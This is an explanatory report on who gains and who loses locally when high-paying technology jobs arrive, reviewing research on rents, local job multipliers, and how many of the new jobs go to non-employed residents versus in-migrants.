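# Who gains and who pays when high-paying technology jobs arrive: effects on local people without those jobs

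## What happens when high-paying technology jobs arrive in a place?

When a software, AI, electronics or biotechnology firm hires well-paid staff in a city, it also affects people it doesn't employ. The new staff rent and buy homes, eat in restaurants, visit dentists and pay taxes. Some of their neighbours find work or earn more because of that spending. Others pay higher rents without any new income. Economists use the word "incidence" for how the gains and costs are divided among people once wages, prices and rents have adjusted.

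A new machine or program raises productivity by letting a worker produce more in an hour, and the employer sells the extra output. Part of the proceeds goes to workers, because rival firms would also pay more for someone who produces more. The rest goes to shareholders, or to customers as lower prices. "Automation-driven wage gains" are the workers' part, which is higher pay for the engineers who build the technology and the staff who use it. That part may be small. Hornbeck and Moretti (2019), in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, note that the link between wages and productivity in national data appears to have weakened, and that labour's share of output appears to be declining in many countries.

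### The residents

A nurse, a job-seeker and a pensioner on the same street can fare quite differently when a technology firm arrives. The nurse's wage may rise and the job-seeker may find work, but the pensioner will not take a job whatever the firm does. Whether they own or rent their homes can matter as much as whether they have a job.

It also matters whether a person lived in the place before the jobs arrived. Take a town of 100,000 adults with an average income of $50,000, where 60,000 people have jobs. If 10,000 engineers move in, each earning $200,000, average income rises to about $63,600 and the employment rate (the share of adults with a job) rises from 60 to almost 64 per cent. Both figures rise even though no incumbent resident (someone who already lived there) has gained a job or any income. Much of the disagreement about technology booms comes from using city averages that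 combine incumbents with in-migrants.

In October 2026, about four in ten adults in the United States had no job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the country had 275.7 million civilians aged 16 and over living outside institutions, of whom 163.6 million were employed. Of the other 112 million, 7.1 million were officially unemployed, which generally means that they had no job, were available for one and had looked in the past four weeks. The remaining 105.0 million were outside the labour force.

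Most people outside the labour force do not currently want a job; only 6.0 million do. Age explains much of this. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People not in the labor force by desire and availability for work*, 66.2 million of the people outside the labour force are 55 or older, and only 1.8 million of these want work. In official figures for 2022, among people who neither worked nor looked for work at any time that year, 48.8 million gave retirement as the reason, 15.0 million study, 14.5 million illness or disability, and 13.1 million caring for a home or family.

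Including the unemployed, about 13 million people without a job want one, fewer than one in eight of the non-employed. That is roughly how many people a new employer could help directly by hiring, though others may also take jobs, such as students who graduate or carers offered the right hours. Disabled people are much less likely to be employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026) puts their employment rate at 38.1 per cent between the ages of 16 and 64, against 74.8 per cent for other people of those ages. Only about 3 per cent of disabled people outside the labour force wanted a job.

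The unemployment rate is a poor measure of how this population is doing. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The rate falls when people stop looking for work, even if they haven't found jobs. The employment rate doesn't have this problem, but it falls as a population ages. Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* also attributes most of the past year's decline in participation to ageing.

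### Where a new salary goes

Suppose a technology job brings the town a household with a typical income for the top fifth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average household in the highest-income fifth received $286,188 before tax in 2025 and spent $159,512. The other 44 per cent of its income went mostly to income tax and saving. Much of that money leaves town at once because it goes to the federal and state governments or is invested elsewhere. The tax money helps local people without jobs only if a government spends it on their services or benefits.

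Housing takes the largest share of what remains. The average American household devotes 33.9 per cent of its spending to housing. For this household, that would be about $54,000 a year, though richer households probably devote a smaller share. The money goes to a landlord or a mortgage lender, who may be anywhere. The household's bid for a home can also raise the price that everyone else pays for housing nearby.

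Money spent in shops and on services is more likely to go towards local wages. If the newcomers divided their spending as the average household does, they would spend about $8,000 a year on eating out and about $12,600 on healthcare, including insurance. Some of this money still leaves the area, since restaurants buy food from distant suppliers. Transport takes another 16.5 per cent of the average budget, much of it for cars and fuel that come from elsewhere.

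The new salary can therefore affect residents without technology jobs by creating jobs, raising wages or rents, increasing funding for public services, or changing which nearby shops and services are open and what they charge.

Officials court technology employers in particular because they bring in outside money. A software company, like a car maker, is a tradable firm, which means it sells mostly to customers elsewhere. A non-tradable firm, such as a barber or a clinic, sells to people nearby, and a new barber may take customers from an old one. According to *A spatial analysis of employment multipliers in the U.S* (Gerolimetto and Magrini, 2015), the number of non-tradable jobs that follow from a tradable one rises with the skill level of the new jobs, residents' taste for local services, and the amount of labour those services need. The number falls when housing and labour are in short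 supply, because higher costs then crowd out other employers.

### A household's accounts

A simple sum shows how these changes combine for one household:

change in living standard ≈ (wage share of income × wage growth) + (transfer share of income × transfer growth) − (housing share of spending × rent growth)

Suppose local wages rise by 5 per cent and rents by 10 per cent, while transfers (pensions, benefits and similar payments) stay the same. The table applies the calculation to five invented households. The first three spend the average share, about 34 per cent, on housing.

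| Household | Wage term | Housing term | Change in living standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who rents | +5.0% | −3.4% | +1.6% |
| Renting couple, half wages and half pension | +2.5% | −3.4% | −0.9% |
| Retired or disabled renter | 0 | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| Retired renter, half of spending on housing | 0 | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| Retired owner without a mortgage | 0 | 0 | 0, and a more valuable home |

Wage growth adds nothing to the income of a household with no earner. Government transfers seldom make up for this. For example, Social Security, the federal pension, rises with national prices, regardless of rents in any one city.

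The sum leaves out the large effect of being hired, because it multiplies growth by the wage share of income, which is zero for this household. The average household in the lowest-income fifth received $18,125 in 2025 and spent $37,935, some of it presumably from savings or borrowing. A job paying $15,000 a year would raise its income by more than 80 per cent before any loss of benefits. A 10 per cent rent rise would cost it about $1,300 if it rented and spent the average share on housing. At those figures, one new job offsets the rent increases of nearly twelve such households, though most of the people paying the higher rent would not be the ones who get the job.

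Unlike renters, homeowners gain when housing costs rise, because their homes become more valuable. A fixed mortgage payment does not rise with local rents, and many older owners have no mortgage. According to official figures cited by the personal-finance company NerdWallet, about 54 per cent of homeowners over 65 had no mortgage in 2024, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 45 to 54. But to use the gain, an owner has to sell, borrow against the house or leave it to heirs, and in the meantime the property tax bill may go up.

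### Why gains can end up in land

Rents rise because workers move to cities that offer better pay for the same cost of living, and compete for homes there. They keep coming until the next person who might move sees no advantage in it. Economists call this point spatial equilibrium. It does not make everyone equally well off, since many people are attached to a place by family or habit and would need a large gain to leave.

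In the oldest versions of the theory, workers move freely and the supply of housing is fixed, so landowners take the whole gain. Hornbeck and Moretti use a version with two cities in which neither assumption has to hold. When productivity in city 1 rises, the share of the rise that its workers keep, after paying their higher rents, is

(βk₂ + h + s) ÷ (β(k₁ + k₂) + 2h + s)

Here β is the share of a budget spent on housing, and k₁ and k₂ measure how steeply housing costs rise in each city as people arrive. Attachment to place is measured by s, and h measures how quickly extra workers become less productive. Workers keep all of the gain if nobody will move, which makes s infinite, and none of it if city 1 cannot build at all, which makes k₁ infinite.

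As an example with invented values, suppose productivity rises by 10 per cent, with β and h at 0.3, s at 0.5 and k₂ at 1. Workers then gain about 7.1 per cent after rent in a city where building is easy (k₁ of 0.5), but 3.8 per cent in one where it is difficult (k₁ of 5).

Everyone in this model works and rents. A renter with no job and a fixed income would pay the same higher rent but receive none of the higher wage. On the same values, that renter would lose about 1 per cent in the first city and 5.2 per cent in the second, where housing is scarce. The scarcity also halves the worker's gain. If workers elsewhere were much less willing to move (s of 5), fewer newcomers would compete for homes, and the non-employed renter's loss in the second city would shrink to about 2 per cent.

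Workers who move also affect the places they leave. In Hornbeck and Moretti's example, when workers leave Dallas for a booming Houston, wages rise and rents fall in Dallas. Renters in Dallas may therefore benefit from a boom that hurts renters in Houston.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Comparing cities that have many technology jobs with cities that have few is not enough to measure the effects of those jobs. A good university, better transport or falling crime may attract both employers and residents, in which case rents would have risen even without the firms. Causation may also run in reverse, with employers drawn to a growing population and plenty of shops and clinics.

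Researchers often deal with this by using a shift-share instrument, also known as a Bartik instrument after the economist Timothy Bartik. *Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs* (2024) counts his 1991 work among the method's origins. The method predicts a city's growth from its initial mix of industries and how those industries later grew in the rest of the country. Suppose computing grows by 20 per cent nationally and textiles do not grow. A city that began with 60 per cent of its output in computing and the rest in textiles is predicted to grow by 12 per cent, and a city with the opposite mix by 8 per cent. Researchers then check whether wages and rents rose more where predicted growth was higher. A new local university cannot affect the prediction, because the initial mix predates it and the growth figures come from elsewhere.

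Estimates depend on the method. Gerolimetto and Magrini report that Moretti's earlier estimate of non-tradable jobs per tradable job fell from 2.77 to 1.59 once he used an instrumental variable.

The method still needs an assumption, and *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025) describes two that can support it. Either the national changes are many and as good as random, or the cities' starting mixes of industries are unrelated to other changes about to happen there. Both are harder to defend for technology than for industry as a whole. A national software boom is a single event even if it affects many cities, and the cities that started with a lot of software may already have been developing differently.

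Hornbeck and Moretti checked their results with four instruments, based on industry productivity, patents, exports and share prices. The instruments favoured largely different cities but produced similar results. Across 193 metropolitan areas, a 1 per cent rise in manufacturing productivity during the 1980s raised annual earnings by 1.45 per cent by 2000, rents by 1.47 per cent and home values by 2.46 per cent. After accounting for local prices, renters were 0.62 per cent better off. Workers who already owned their homes gained between 1.11 and 1.60 per cent, depending on how one counts the increase in the home's value.

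These figures concern factories and cover only people in full-time private-sector work. Subtracting a renter's extra purchasing power from their extra earnings still gives the rise in the local cost of living, about 0.83 per cent for each 1 per cent of productivity growth. A retired or disabled renter with the same spending pattern and a fixed income would have lost that much purchasing power. In the average city, where manufacturing productivity grew by 5.3 per cent over the decade, such a renter would have lost about 4.4 per cent, relative to one in a city with no such growth.

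## How many other local jobs does a technology job create?

Published estimates range from less than one extra local job for each technology job to five or more. Most of the later American estimates are well below five. The difference matters most to people without work, who would have far more job openings at the high end of the range.

The local job multiplier measures how many local jobs a new technology job creates. Some economists count the technology job itself and others leave it out, so a multiplier of 1.5 in one study can mean the same as 0.5 in another. Here, "extra jobs" excludes the technology job.

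### From one salary to another

A software firm spends some of the money it brings in from outside the area on local caterers, cleaners and lawyers. It pays some to its staff, who spend part of it nearby. Restaurants and clinics that get busier hire more workers, who also spend some of their wages locally.

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how many local jobs one household's spending can support. Suppose an engineer's household spends $60,000 a year on local services, and half of this becomes local wages. That $30,000 would fund three-quarters of a job paying $40,000 a year. If a quarter of each new worker's pay also becomes local wages, later rounds of spending would bring the total to one job.

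Five extra jobs at $40,000 each would cost employers $200,000 a year in wages. The average household in the top fifth of incomes spends about $160,000 a year on everything, including housing, so the newcomer's own spending almost certainly can't fully account for a multiplier of five.

Some of the difference could come from local suppliers, and some from other firms that follow the first. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, describe how firms can become more productive when similar firms are nearby, because they find specialised staff more easily and pick up ideas and workers from one another. Economists call these benefits agglomeration economies. If one technology employer attracts others, their jobs add to the total.

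### Why some of the jobs disappear again

Growth also forces other local employers to pay more for staff and premises. A restaurant can pass some of the cost on to its customers, but a furniture factory that sells nationally competes with factories in cheaper towns, so it may shrink or leave.

Moretti and Thulin (2012), in *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*, explain that an inflow of workers limits these losses by holding wages down, which makes the multiplier larger. The inflow also means that newcomers take more of the jobs, so a larger multiplier is not always better for existing residents.

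Higher costs take longer to have an effect than new spending does, so an early count of extra jobs can overstate the lasting gain. In a policy brief, *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019), Bartik and Sotherland describe what typically follows when an employer creates 100 jobs. About 40 other jobs appear almost at once, and suppliers and shops add another 50 as they expand, bringing the total to about 90 after two years. Higher costs then eliminate about 40 jobs, leaving about 50 extra jobs after five years.

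During the pandemic, local service workers lost work as highly paid workers spent less nearby. Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, reported on research into dense cities where highly paid office workers began to work from home in 2020. Service workers in those cities lost hours, and their earnings fell much more than those of other American workers. The pattern remained when the researchers left out New York and San Francisco.

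### Where "five jobs per high-tech job" comes from

The economist Enrico Moretti published the figure in 2010. Using census data on more than 200 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000, he estimated how much faster local services grew where manufacturing grew faster. He used a shift-share instrument to isolate the manufacturing growth that came from national trends.

Moretti's method gives an elasticity, which relates one percentage change to another. As Moretti and Thulin restate the result, a 10 per cent rise in a city's manufacturing jobs leads to a 3.3 per cent rise in its jobs in local goods and services. The elasticity is therefore 0.33. Converting it into jobs requires the relative size of the two sectors:

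extra jobs per tradable job = elasticity × (non-tradable jobs ÷ tradable jobs)

In a city with 100,000 manufacturing jobs and 480,000 non-tradable (local service) jobs, a 10 per cent increase in manufacturing adds 10,000 jobs. A 3.3 per cent increase in local services adds about 15,800, or roughly 1.6 for each new manufacturing job. Moretti's exact figure is 1.59.

Moretti estimates that each high-tech job creates 4.9 other local jobs. The calculation multiplies an elasticity by the number of local service jobs per high-tech job, which is large because high-tech employers have a small share of jobs in most cities. A small error in the elasticity therefore causes a large error in the estimate. If a city had 50 local service jobs for every high-tech job, an elasticity of 0.1 would imply five extra jobs for each new high-tech job, while an elasticity of 0.06 would imply three.

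Moretti's figure also applies to a different kind of employer from today's software and AI firms. He counted only manufacturing as tradable, so his "high-tech" firms made products such as computers and electronics. He grouped software companies with local services. If software firms grew alongside chip makers, their engineers would have counted as extra local service jobs.

The Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2022), a business-backed research group, used Moretti's framework and got a similar estimate of 4.4 extra jobs per high-tech job.

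### Redoing the estimate

Jasper van Dijk, an economist at Oxford, used Moretti's files to reproduce the main estimate of 1.59 exactly. In *Local Multipliers In United States Cities* (2015), he then changed the choices that produced it.

The largest drop in the multiplier, to 1.03, came from a group of changes to how the estimate treats industries. Van Dijk moved services that sell to distant customers, such as finance in New York, into the tradable sector and removed farming and mining from local services. He also measured the relative size of the two sectors over both decades, whereas Moretti had used only 1990.

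Two other changes mattered less. Weighting each city by its size at the start of each decade gave a multiplier of 1.49. Leaving a city's own growth out of the national trend used to predict that growth gave 1.38. With all the changes in place, the multiplier was 0.84. The fall in the elasticity from 0.34 to 0.22 accounts for more than half of the drop, and the smaller ratio between the sectors accounts for the rest.

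Van Dijk's other estimates for U.S. cities range from about 0.2 to 1.7 extra jobs per tradable job. *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017) found 1.6 to 1.7, close to Moretti's result, although van Dijk's 2014 working paper of the same title had put the figure at 1.02. In 2018 van Dijk reported a range equivalent to 0.17 to 0.93, depending on the data, the controls and the definition of a tradable industry. Van Dijk also estimated that 100 tradable jobs led to 109 others, 81 of them for current residents.

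In the 2017 paper, each high-wage worker in a tradable industry brought 2.0 to 2.3 extra jobs, while low-wage workers in those industries had no statistically significant effect.

Bartik and Sotherland's more basic objection is that Moretti's method compares growth in local services with the net growth in manufacturing, which leaves out the manufacturing jobs that new ones displace. In their hypothetical example, national demand would give a city 1,000 new manufacturing jobs, but higher local costs eliminate 250 others, so the sector grows by 750. Local services also grow by 750 jobs, so Moretti's method gives one extra job per manufacturing job. But a town that attracts a plant with 1,000 workers gains only 1,500 jobs in total, or half an extra job for each one at the plant.

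Their own approach relates total private employment to the original change in demand. It covers 691 commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) between 1998 and 2016 and follows each change in demand for five years. The typical result is about half an extra job. When they compared only the start and end of a single decade, as Moretti did, the result ranged from 0.6 extra jobs to a loss of 0.1, depending on the decade.

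*Local job multipliers revisited* (Osman and Kemeny, 2022) also found that each new tradable job in the United States created half an extra job, and each new high-tech job created less than one.

Officials often hear higher estimates. When Amazon planned new offices in New York, one forecast was for 170 other jobs in the state for every 100 at Amazon. Bartik and Sotherland estimate that the usual figure is about 90 for a state, 50 for a commuting zone and only 10 for a single county, so many of the extra jobs may be outside the new employer's county.

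### The advantage of an existing cluster

Bartik and Sotherland find that a new high-tech job creates many more other local jobs than the average new job does, but only in some places. In the fifth of commuting zones with the highest share of high-tech employment, each new high-tech job creates about 1.9 others. In zones with an average share, it creates about 0.7, only slightly more than a job in any other industry.

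Bartik and Sotherland find that high-tech jobs create more additional local jobs than other jobs do once high-tech industries provide roughly 15 per cent of local employment, compared with 12.4 per cent in the average zone. Where the share is low, they find little or no extra employment from high-tech jobs. A town trying to attract its first technology company is therefore unlikely to see a multiplier as large as Silicon Valley's.

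Even in a cluster, the multiplier of 1.9 is uncertain for software and AI. Bartik and Sotherland call an industry high-tech if its share of scientists, engineers and technicians is more than twice the national average, which includes car making. Kokomo, Indiana, therefore ranks among the most high-tech places in the country. When they narrowed the definition to industries with a higher share of technical staff, the difference between high-tech and other multipliers was no longer statistically significant. These narrower estimates are imprecise, however, so they do not rule out a larger multiplier for high-tech jobs.

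Bartik and Sotherland count employment in every industry, so the extra jobs in a cluster may include more technology jobs. If an AI company attracts another, the multiplier rises, but an unemployed shop worker gains only from what the second company and its staff spend locally.

Technology may have little to do with the larger multipliers. A British centre that reviews research on local growth notes in *What does the evidence tell us about the employment multiplier effect* that many high-tech jobs are also high-skilled, and the skills may explain the effect. Osman and Kemeny find that better-paid tradable industries create more local jobs. If pay is the cause, a company that brings lawyers or bankers could create as many other local jobs as one that brings programmers.

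### Sweden and the rest of Europe

Moretti and Thulin used records of every employed person in Sweden, grouped into 51 labour market regions. Between 1995 and 2007, each tradable job led to 0.48 extra jobs in local services, less than a third of Moretti's American figure. A high-tech manufacturing job led to about one extra service job, and a tradable job held by a graduate led to about three. The effect of a low-tech manufacturing job was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates exclude Stockholm because it is so large that its growth drives the national trends. Including it makes the multipliers larger.

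Moretti and Thulin suggest that the Swedish average is lower because Swedes move less between regions and have more generous unemployment benefits. Both would make it harder for growing firms to find staff without raising pay. The Swedish figure for graduate jobs is as high as the American one, even though Sweden's smaller pay gaps should have reduced the difference between the figures for graduate and other jobs.

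In *Local high-tech job multipliers in Europe*, Goos, Konings and Vandeweyer (2018) found a much larger effect across 227 regions of the European Union. Each high-tech job was associated with 3.9 to 4.4 extra jobs between 2000 and 2010. They estimated the number of jobs directly, without converting an elasticity, and excluded each region's own growth from the trend used to predict that growth. Two of van Dijk's criticisms therefore do not apply to their study.

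But the European average depends heavily on the south. The multiplier was between 5.2 and 5.8 in Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus and Malta, and it was not statistically significant in any other group of countries. For northern and western Europe, the method could barely predict high-tech growth at all, and one version produced the absurd estimate that each high-tech job destroyed 25 others. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the true effect there is large or small.

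Goos and colleagues link the regional differences to the supply of workers. The multiplier was larger in poorer regions and in regions where a larger share of high-tech workers had non-technical jobs. They suggest that low-skilled jobs are easier to fill in these regions. The multiplier also appeared larger where more people were moving in, but the evidence was weak and came only from their simplest comparison.

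The table puts the main estimates on one scale.

| Source | Area | Extra jobs per average new job | Extra jobs per high-tech or highly paid job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti (2010), restated by Moretti and Thulin | US cities | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| van Dijk, 2015 | US cities | 0.8 | |
| van Dijk, 2017 | US cities | 1.6–1.7 | 2.0–2.3 (high-wage) |
| van Dijk, 2018 | US cities | 0.2–0.9 | |
| Bartik and Sotherland | US commuting zones | 0.5 | 0.7 with an average high-tech share, 1.9 in the top fifth |
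| Osman and Kemeny | United States | 0.5 | under 1 |
| Moretti and Thulin | Swedish regions | 0.5 | 1 (high-tech), 3 (graduates) |
| Goos and colleagues | EU regions | | 3.9–4.4 |

Bartik and Sotherland's averages cover all industries, while the other averages are for tradable jobs. Based on the American evidence, it is reasonable to expect each technology job to create up to one other local job in an ordinary area and about two in an established cluster. Moretti's data end in 2000 and Bartik and Sotherland's in 2016, so neither dataset covers the current AI boom.

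These are also gains to one area, and What Works Growth, the British centre, warns that the jobs may have moved there from elsewhere.

### What the new jobs are and what they pay

Moretti and Thulin expect growth in restaurants, shops, cleaning, construction, property, personal services, medicine and law. These include some of the worst-paid and best-paid work in a city. In their Swedish data for 2007, people in non-tradable industries earned about 13 per cent less than people with the same schooling in tradable ones. Among graduates, the gap was 22 per cent.

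It is less certain that technology jobs create work for people without degrees. Moretti estimated that in the United States, each tradable job for someone with at least some college education led to two more jobs at that level but no measurable increase in jobs for people with less schooling. Van Dijk found that Moretti had used the wrong ratio to convert elasticities into job multipliers, which made the multipliers almost twice as large as they should have been. When van Dijk made other changes to the analysis, skilled tradable jobs had no statistically significant effect on local service jobs at either education level. In Europe, by contrast, Goos and colleagues found that almost all the extra jobs were outside science and engineering, mainly in services that need fewer qualifications.

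High earners have more reason to buy such services, because an hour spent cleaning or looking after children costs them more in lost earnings than it costs someone on a low wage. Grabner, in *In Service of Affluence*, cites two studies of this demand. Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013) found that when the top tenth's share of income rises, so does demand for services that replace housework. Leonardi (2015) found that educated households devote more of their spending to services that need either very little skill or a great deal, and less to those in between. According to *The New Servant Class*, an article on the website Portside, the economist David Autor calls serving the rich "wealth work". The article describes this work as low-paid and disproportionately done by women.

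Grabner measured which jobs follow when a commuting zone gains tradable workers in the top tenth of American incomes, using data from 1980 to 2018. He defined low-paid service work as occupations with median pay below two-thirds of the national median, in which the typical worker has no college education. Every 100 high earners brought about 67 such jobs. His separate estimates for individual occupations were:

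| Occupation | Extra jobs per 100 high earners |
|---|---|
| Sales, including cashiers and shop assistants | 45 |
| Childcare | 22 |
| Housekeeping | 13 |
| Hairdressing and beauty | 7 (weak evidence) |
| Preparing and serving food | 7 (not statistically significant) |
| Cleaning buildings and tending grounds | 0 |
| Taxi driving and chauffeuring | −1 (not statistically significant) |
| Packing | −10 |

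Grabner was surprised to find no effect on food work, since eating out replaces cooking much as a nanny replaces a parent's time. He suggests that businesses serving the rich may displace those serving people on middle and low incomes. The number of jobs could then stay the same while poorer residents lost places to eat that they could afford.

Grabner estimates 6.7 extra local jobs per high earner. Only a tenth of these are in low-paid services, or two for every three high earners, which leaves about six per high earner in other occupations. The total is harder to believe than the estimate for low-paid work. It ranged from 2.7 to 8.7 depending on what else he took into account, and the same model implies that each less well-paid tradable job removes about 2.5 local jobs, which Grabner himself finds puzzling.

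## Who fills the new jobs?

In most American areas, people who move in eventually take most of the new jobs. Bartik (2020) estimates that they take eight in ten on average, and that the other two go to residents who would otherwise have no work. These residents get a larger share in the first year and in places where many people are out of work, but they get almost none of the jobs in booming places.

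### The vacancy chain

An employer with a new job to fill can hire a resident who already has a job, a resident without one, or someone who moves to the area. An employed resident who takes the job leaves an old one open, and the old employer then has the same choice. This continues until an employer hires a resident without a job or someone who moves to the area. Bartik (2021), in *Measuring Local Job Distress*, calls this a job vacancy chain.

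Suppose a software firm hires a bookkeeper from a local hospital. The hospital replaces her with a clerk from a garage, and the garage hires a man who has been out of work for a year. He gains from the job at the software firm even though he could not have done it. If the hospital had recruited from another state, the garage would not have had an opening and he would still be looking for work.

An employer's own record of local hiring is therefore a poor guide to who gains. Bartik (2025), in *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people*, cites research on vacancy chains in which in-migrants at first fill only 10 to 20 per cent of new jobs, with little difference between distressed and booming places. The final outcome depends on how often employers along the chain hire non-employed residents rather than in-migrants. If the odds are the same at every vacancy:

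share of chains that end with a non-employed resident = n ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the percentage of vacancies that go to non-employed residents, and m is the percentage that go to in-migrants. If in-migrants fill 15 of every 100 vacancies in a town and non-employed residents fill 4, 21 per cent of chains end with a non-employed resident. If each group fills 15, half of them do. In both towns, the software firm could truthfully report that 85 per cent of its recruits were local.

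### From the first year to the fifth

Foschi, House and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, measured how the outcome changes over time. They used a shift-share instrument to predict changes in labour demand between 1976 and 2016, and followed each change for five years in 48 states, 721 commuting zones and 3,049 counties. They divided growth in the number of employed residents into three parts: lower unemployment, higher participation (more people working or looking for work) and a larger population.

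| Area and time | Lower unemployment | Higher participation | Larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, first year | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| States, after five years | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| Commuting zones, first year | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Commuting zones, after five years | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Counties, first year | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Counties, after five years | 6% | 40% | 54% |

At first, nearly all the added employment comes from people who already live in the area. After five years, population growth accounts for more than half of it at every geographic level. In commuting zones, lower unemployment contributes almost nothing by then, but higher labour force participation still does. This lasting rise in participation is encouraging for carers and others who were not looking for work, if they are the people who joined the labour force.

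Residents may not have filled all the jobs that the calculation leaves to them, because newcomers with jobs also raise the employment rate. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 500 of them employed, and newcomers who arrive alone fill all ten new jobs. Employment rises by 2 per cent and population by 1 per cent, so the calculation would attribute only half of the job growth to population growth, although no resident had found work. Foschi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Children and partners without jobs who come with newcomers lower the employment rate, but people who move for work are mostly young adults. The table's 43 per cent share for residents of commuting zones is therefore probably too high.

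The researchers repeated the analysis with three other causes of local job growth or loss: military spending, the fall in house prices during the Great Recession, and competition from Chinese imports. Population change accounted for 52 to 68 per cent of the five-year change in employment in all but one case. When military spending rose in a metropolitan area, the figure was only 9 per cent. That estimate is imprecise and covers a shorter period, but it may mean that some kinds of employer attract fewer newcomers than others.

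Technology employers probably draw in more newcomers than other employers do, because technology jobs cluster in urban, rich and educated counties, where population growth accounts for more of the growth in employment. After five years, its share was 64 per cent in the fifth of counties with the highest incomes and 45 per cent in the rest. It was 62 per cent in more educated counties and 49 per cent in less educated ones, and 55 per cent in urban counties and 42 per cent in rural ones. In the high-income counties, the added demand for workers had no measurable effect on unemployment after five years.

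Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026), in *A Shock by Any Other Name?*, found a similar pattern in tax records. Growth in general demand for labour raised the number of people moving into a commuting zone by about 5 per cent, and by more where more residents had degrees. It also cut the number leaving by nearly 3 per cent, so some of the added population is residents who would otherwise have left. Changes in trade had little effect on migration in either direction, and the researchers warn against applying results from one kind of change to another. None of the studies isolates the effect of a boom in software or AI.

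### The longer run

Population keeps growing after the fifth year. Amior and Manning, in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, describe population as always lagging behind employment. According to Foschi and colleagues' summary of that paper, a 10 per cent fall in local employment reduces population by 7 per cent over a decade. If growth works the same way, about 30 per cent of new jobs would be left for residents after ten years.

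Bartik's average of 20 per cent is lower partly because it is an estimate of the long-run effect. It comes from an elasticity in which 1 per cent growth in local employment raises the employment rate by 0.2 per cent of its previous level, which implies that population grows by about 0.8 per cent. Like the five-year figures, the 20 per cent can include newcomers who are more likely to work than existing residents.

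The share of new jobs that go to local people who had no job varies widely by area. In The Liberal Patriot's *Targeting Distressed Places*, Bartik writes that it is around 3 per cent in booming areas and about half in severely distressed ones.

In-migrants compete with residents for work, but their spending also creates jobs. Howard studied moves within the United States from 1997 to 2010 and found that an inflow of people lowered the unemployment rate in the receiving metropolitan area. Bartik's long-run estimates should already reflect some of this effect, since they compare total employment with total population.

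Van Dijk reached opposite conclusions in 2014 and 2016 about who takes the extra jobs in local services. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* (2014) found that workers from other regions took most of them and that current residents had no statistically significant gain. *Investing In Lagging Regions Is Efficient* (2016) estimated that current residents took 81 of 109 extra jobs, but it doesn't show how many of the 81 had been without work. His Oxford thesis, *Local multipliers in tradables and non-tradables* (2017), adds that most of the extra jobs went to high-skilled workers who already lived in the region. The reversal is a good reason not to rely heavily on either result.

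### What 100 technology jobs would mean

At the average American multiplier, a firm that creates 100 technology jobs would lead to 50 others. The table applies each estimate to those 150 jobs, except that van Dijk's figures cover only the extra service jobs and use his own multipliers.

| Estimate | Basis | Non-employed residents who find work |
|---|---|---|
| Foschi and colleagues, commuting zones, first year | Per job in total | 134 |
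| Foschi and colleagues, commuting zones, after five years | Per job in total | 65 |
| Foschi and colleagues, high-income counties, after five years | Per job in total | 54 |
| Bartik, severely distressed area | Per direct job | 68 |
| Bartik, average area | Per job in total | 30 |
| Bartik, booming area | Per job in total | 4 or 5 |
| van Dijk, 2014 | Per direct job, extra jobs only | No significant gain for any residents |
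| van Dijk, 2016 | Per direct job, extra jobs only | 81 residents, some of whom may have had jobs |

The first row counts all 150 jobs as existing from the start, which overstates how fast suppliers and shops expand. Like the other rows for Foschi and colleagues and for Bartik, it also counts every rise in the employment rate as a resident finding work.

In a technology hub, non-employed residents would most plausibly fill between 5 and 30 of the 150 jobs in the long run. Hubs tend to be richer and better educated than the average area, and both features are associated with more in-migration. A bigger multiplier would barely change the result. If 190 other jobs followed instead of 50, as in America's most technology-intensive areas, a 3 per cent share would still mean work for only about nine non-employed residents, compared with 68 in a distressed town with the ordinary multiplier.

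### Why the share is higher where more people lack work

Employers in a town with many job-seekers can fill vacancies locally. Where nearly everyone who wants a job has one, an employer has to recruit from outside the town or poach a worker from another local firm, which then has a vacancy to fill. Bartik adds that non-employed people in distressed areas are more likely to keep the jobs they get.

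Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018), in *Jobs for the Heartland*, found that rising demand for labour has a larger effect on employment in areas where not working has been common. According to Bartik, they studied men of prime working age, and the effect was 44 per cent larger in low-employment areas than in high-employment ones. Their areas were not true labour markets, though, since some were parts of a single county and others spanned 30 or more.

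Bartik's own test used 240 commuting zones and included women and people of all ages from 16. In a zone where 66 per cent of people had jobs, 1 per cent more demand raised the employment rate by 0.57 per cent within a year. Where only 52 per cent had jobs, it rose by 0.77 per cent, about a third more. In Bartik's earlier work on long-run effects, the figures were 0.20 in metropolitan areas with low unemployment and 0.34 in those with high unemployment. These gaps are all much narrower than the gap in his recent articles, which runs from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

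Bartik (2021), in *Long-Run Effects on Employment Rates of Local Demand Shocks*, found that new demand tends to raise employment rates more where demand had been growing slowly, so the effect may be smaller in a fast-growing technology centre.

Van Dijk's later work also suggests that residents gain more where local unemployment is higher. In the 2015 conference version, van Dijk estimated that 100 tradable jobs in a city with 3.7 per cent unemployment led to service jobs for 91 current inhabitants and 60 migrants. For a city with 8.4 per cent unemployment, the estimates were 182 inhabitants and 23 migrants.

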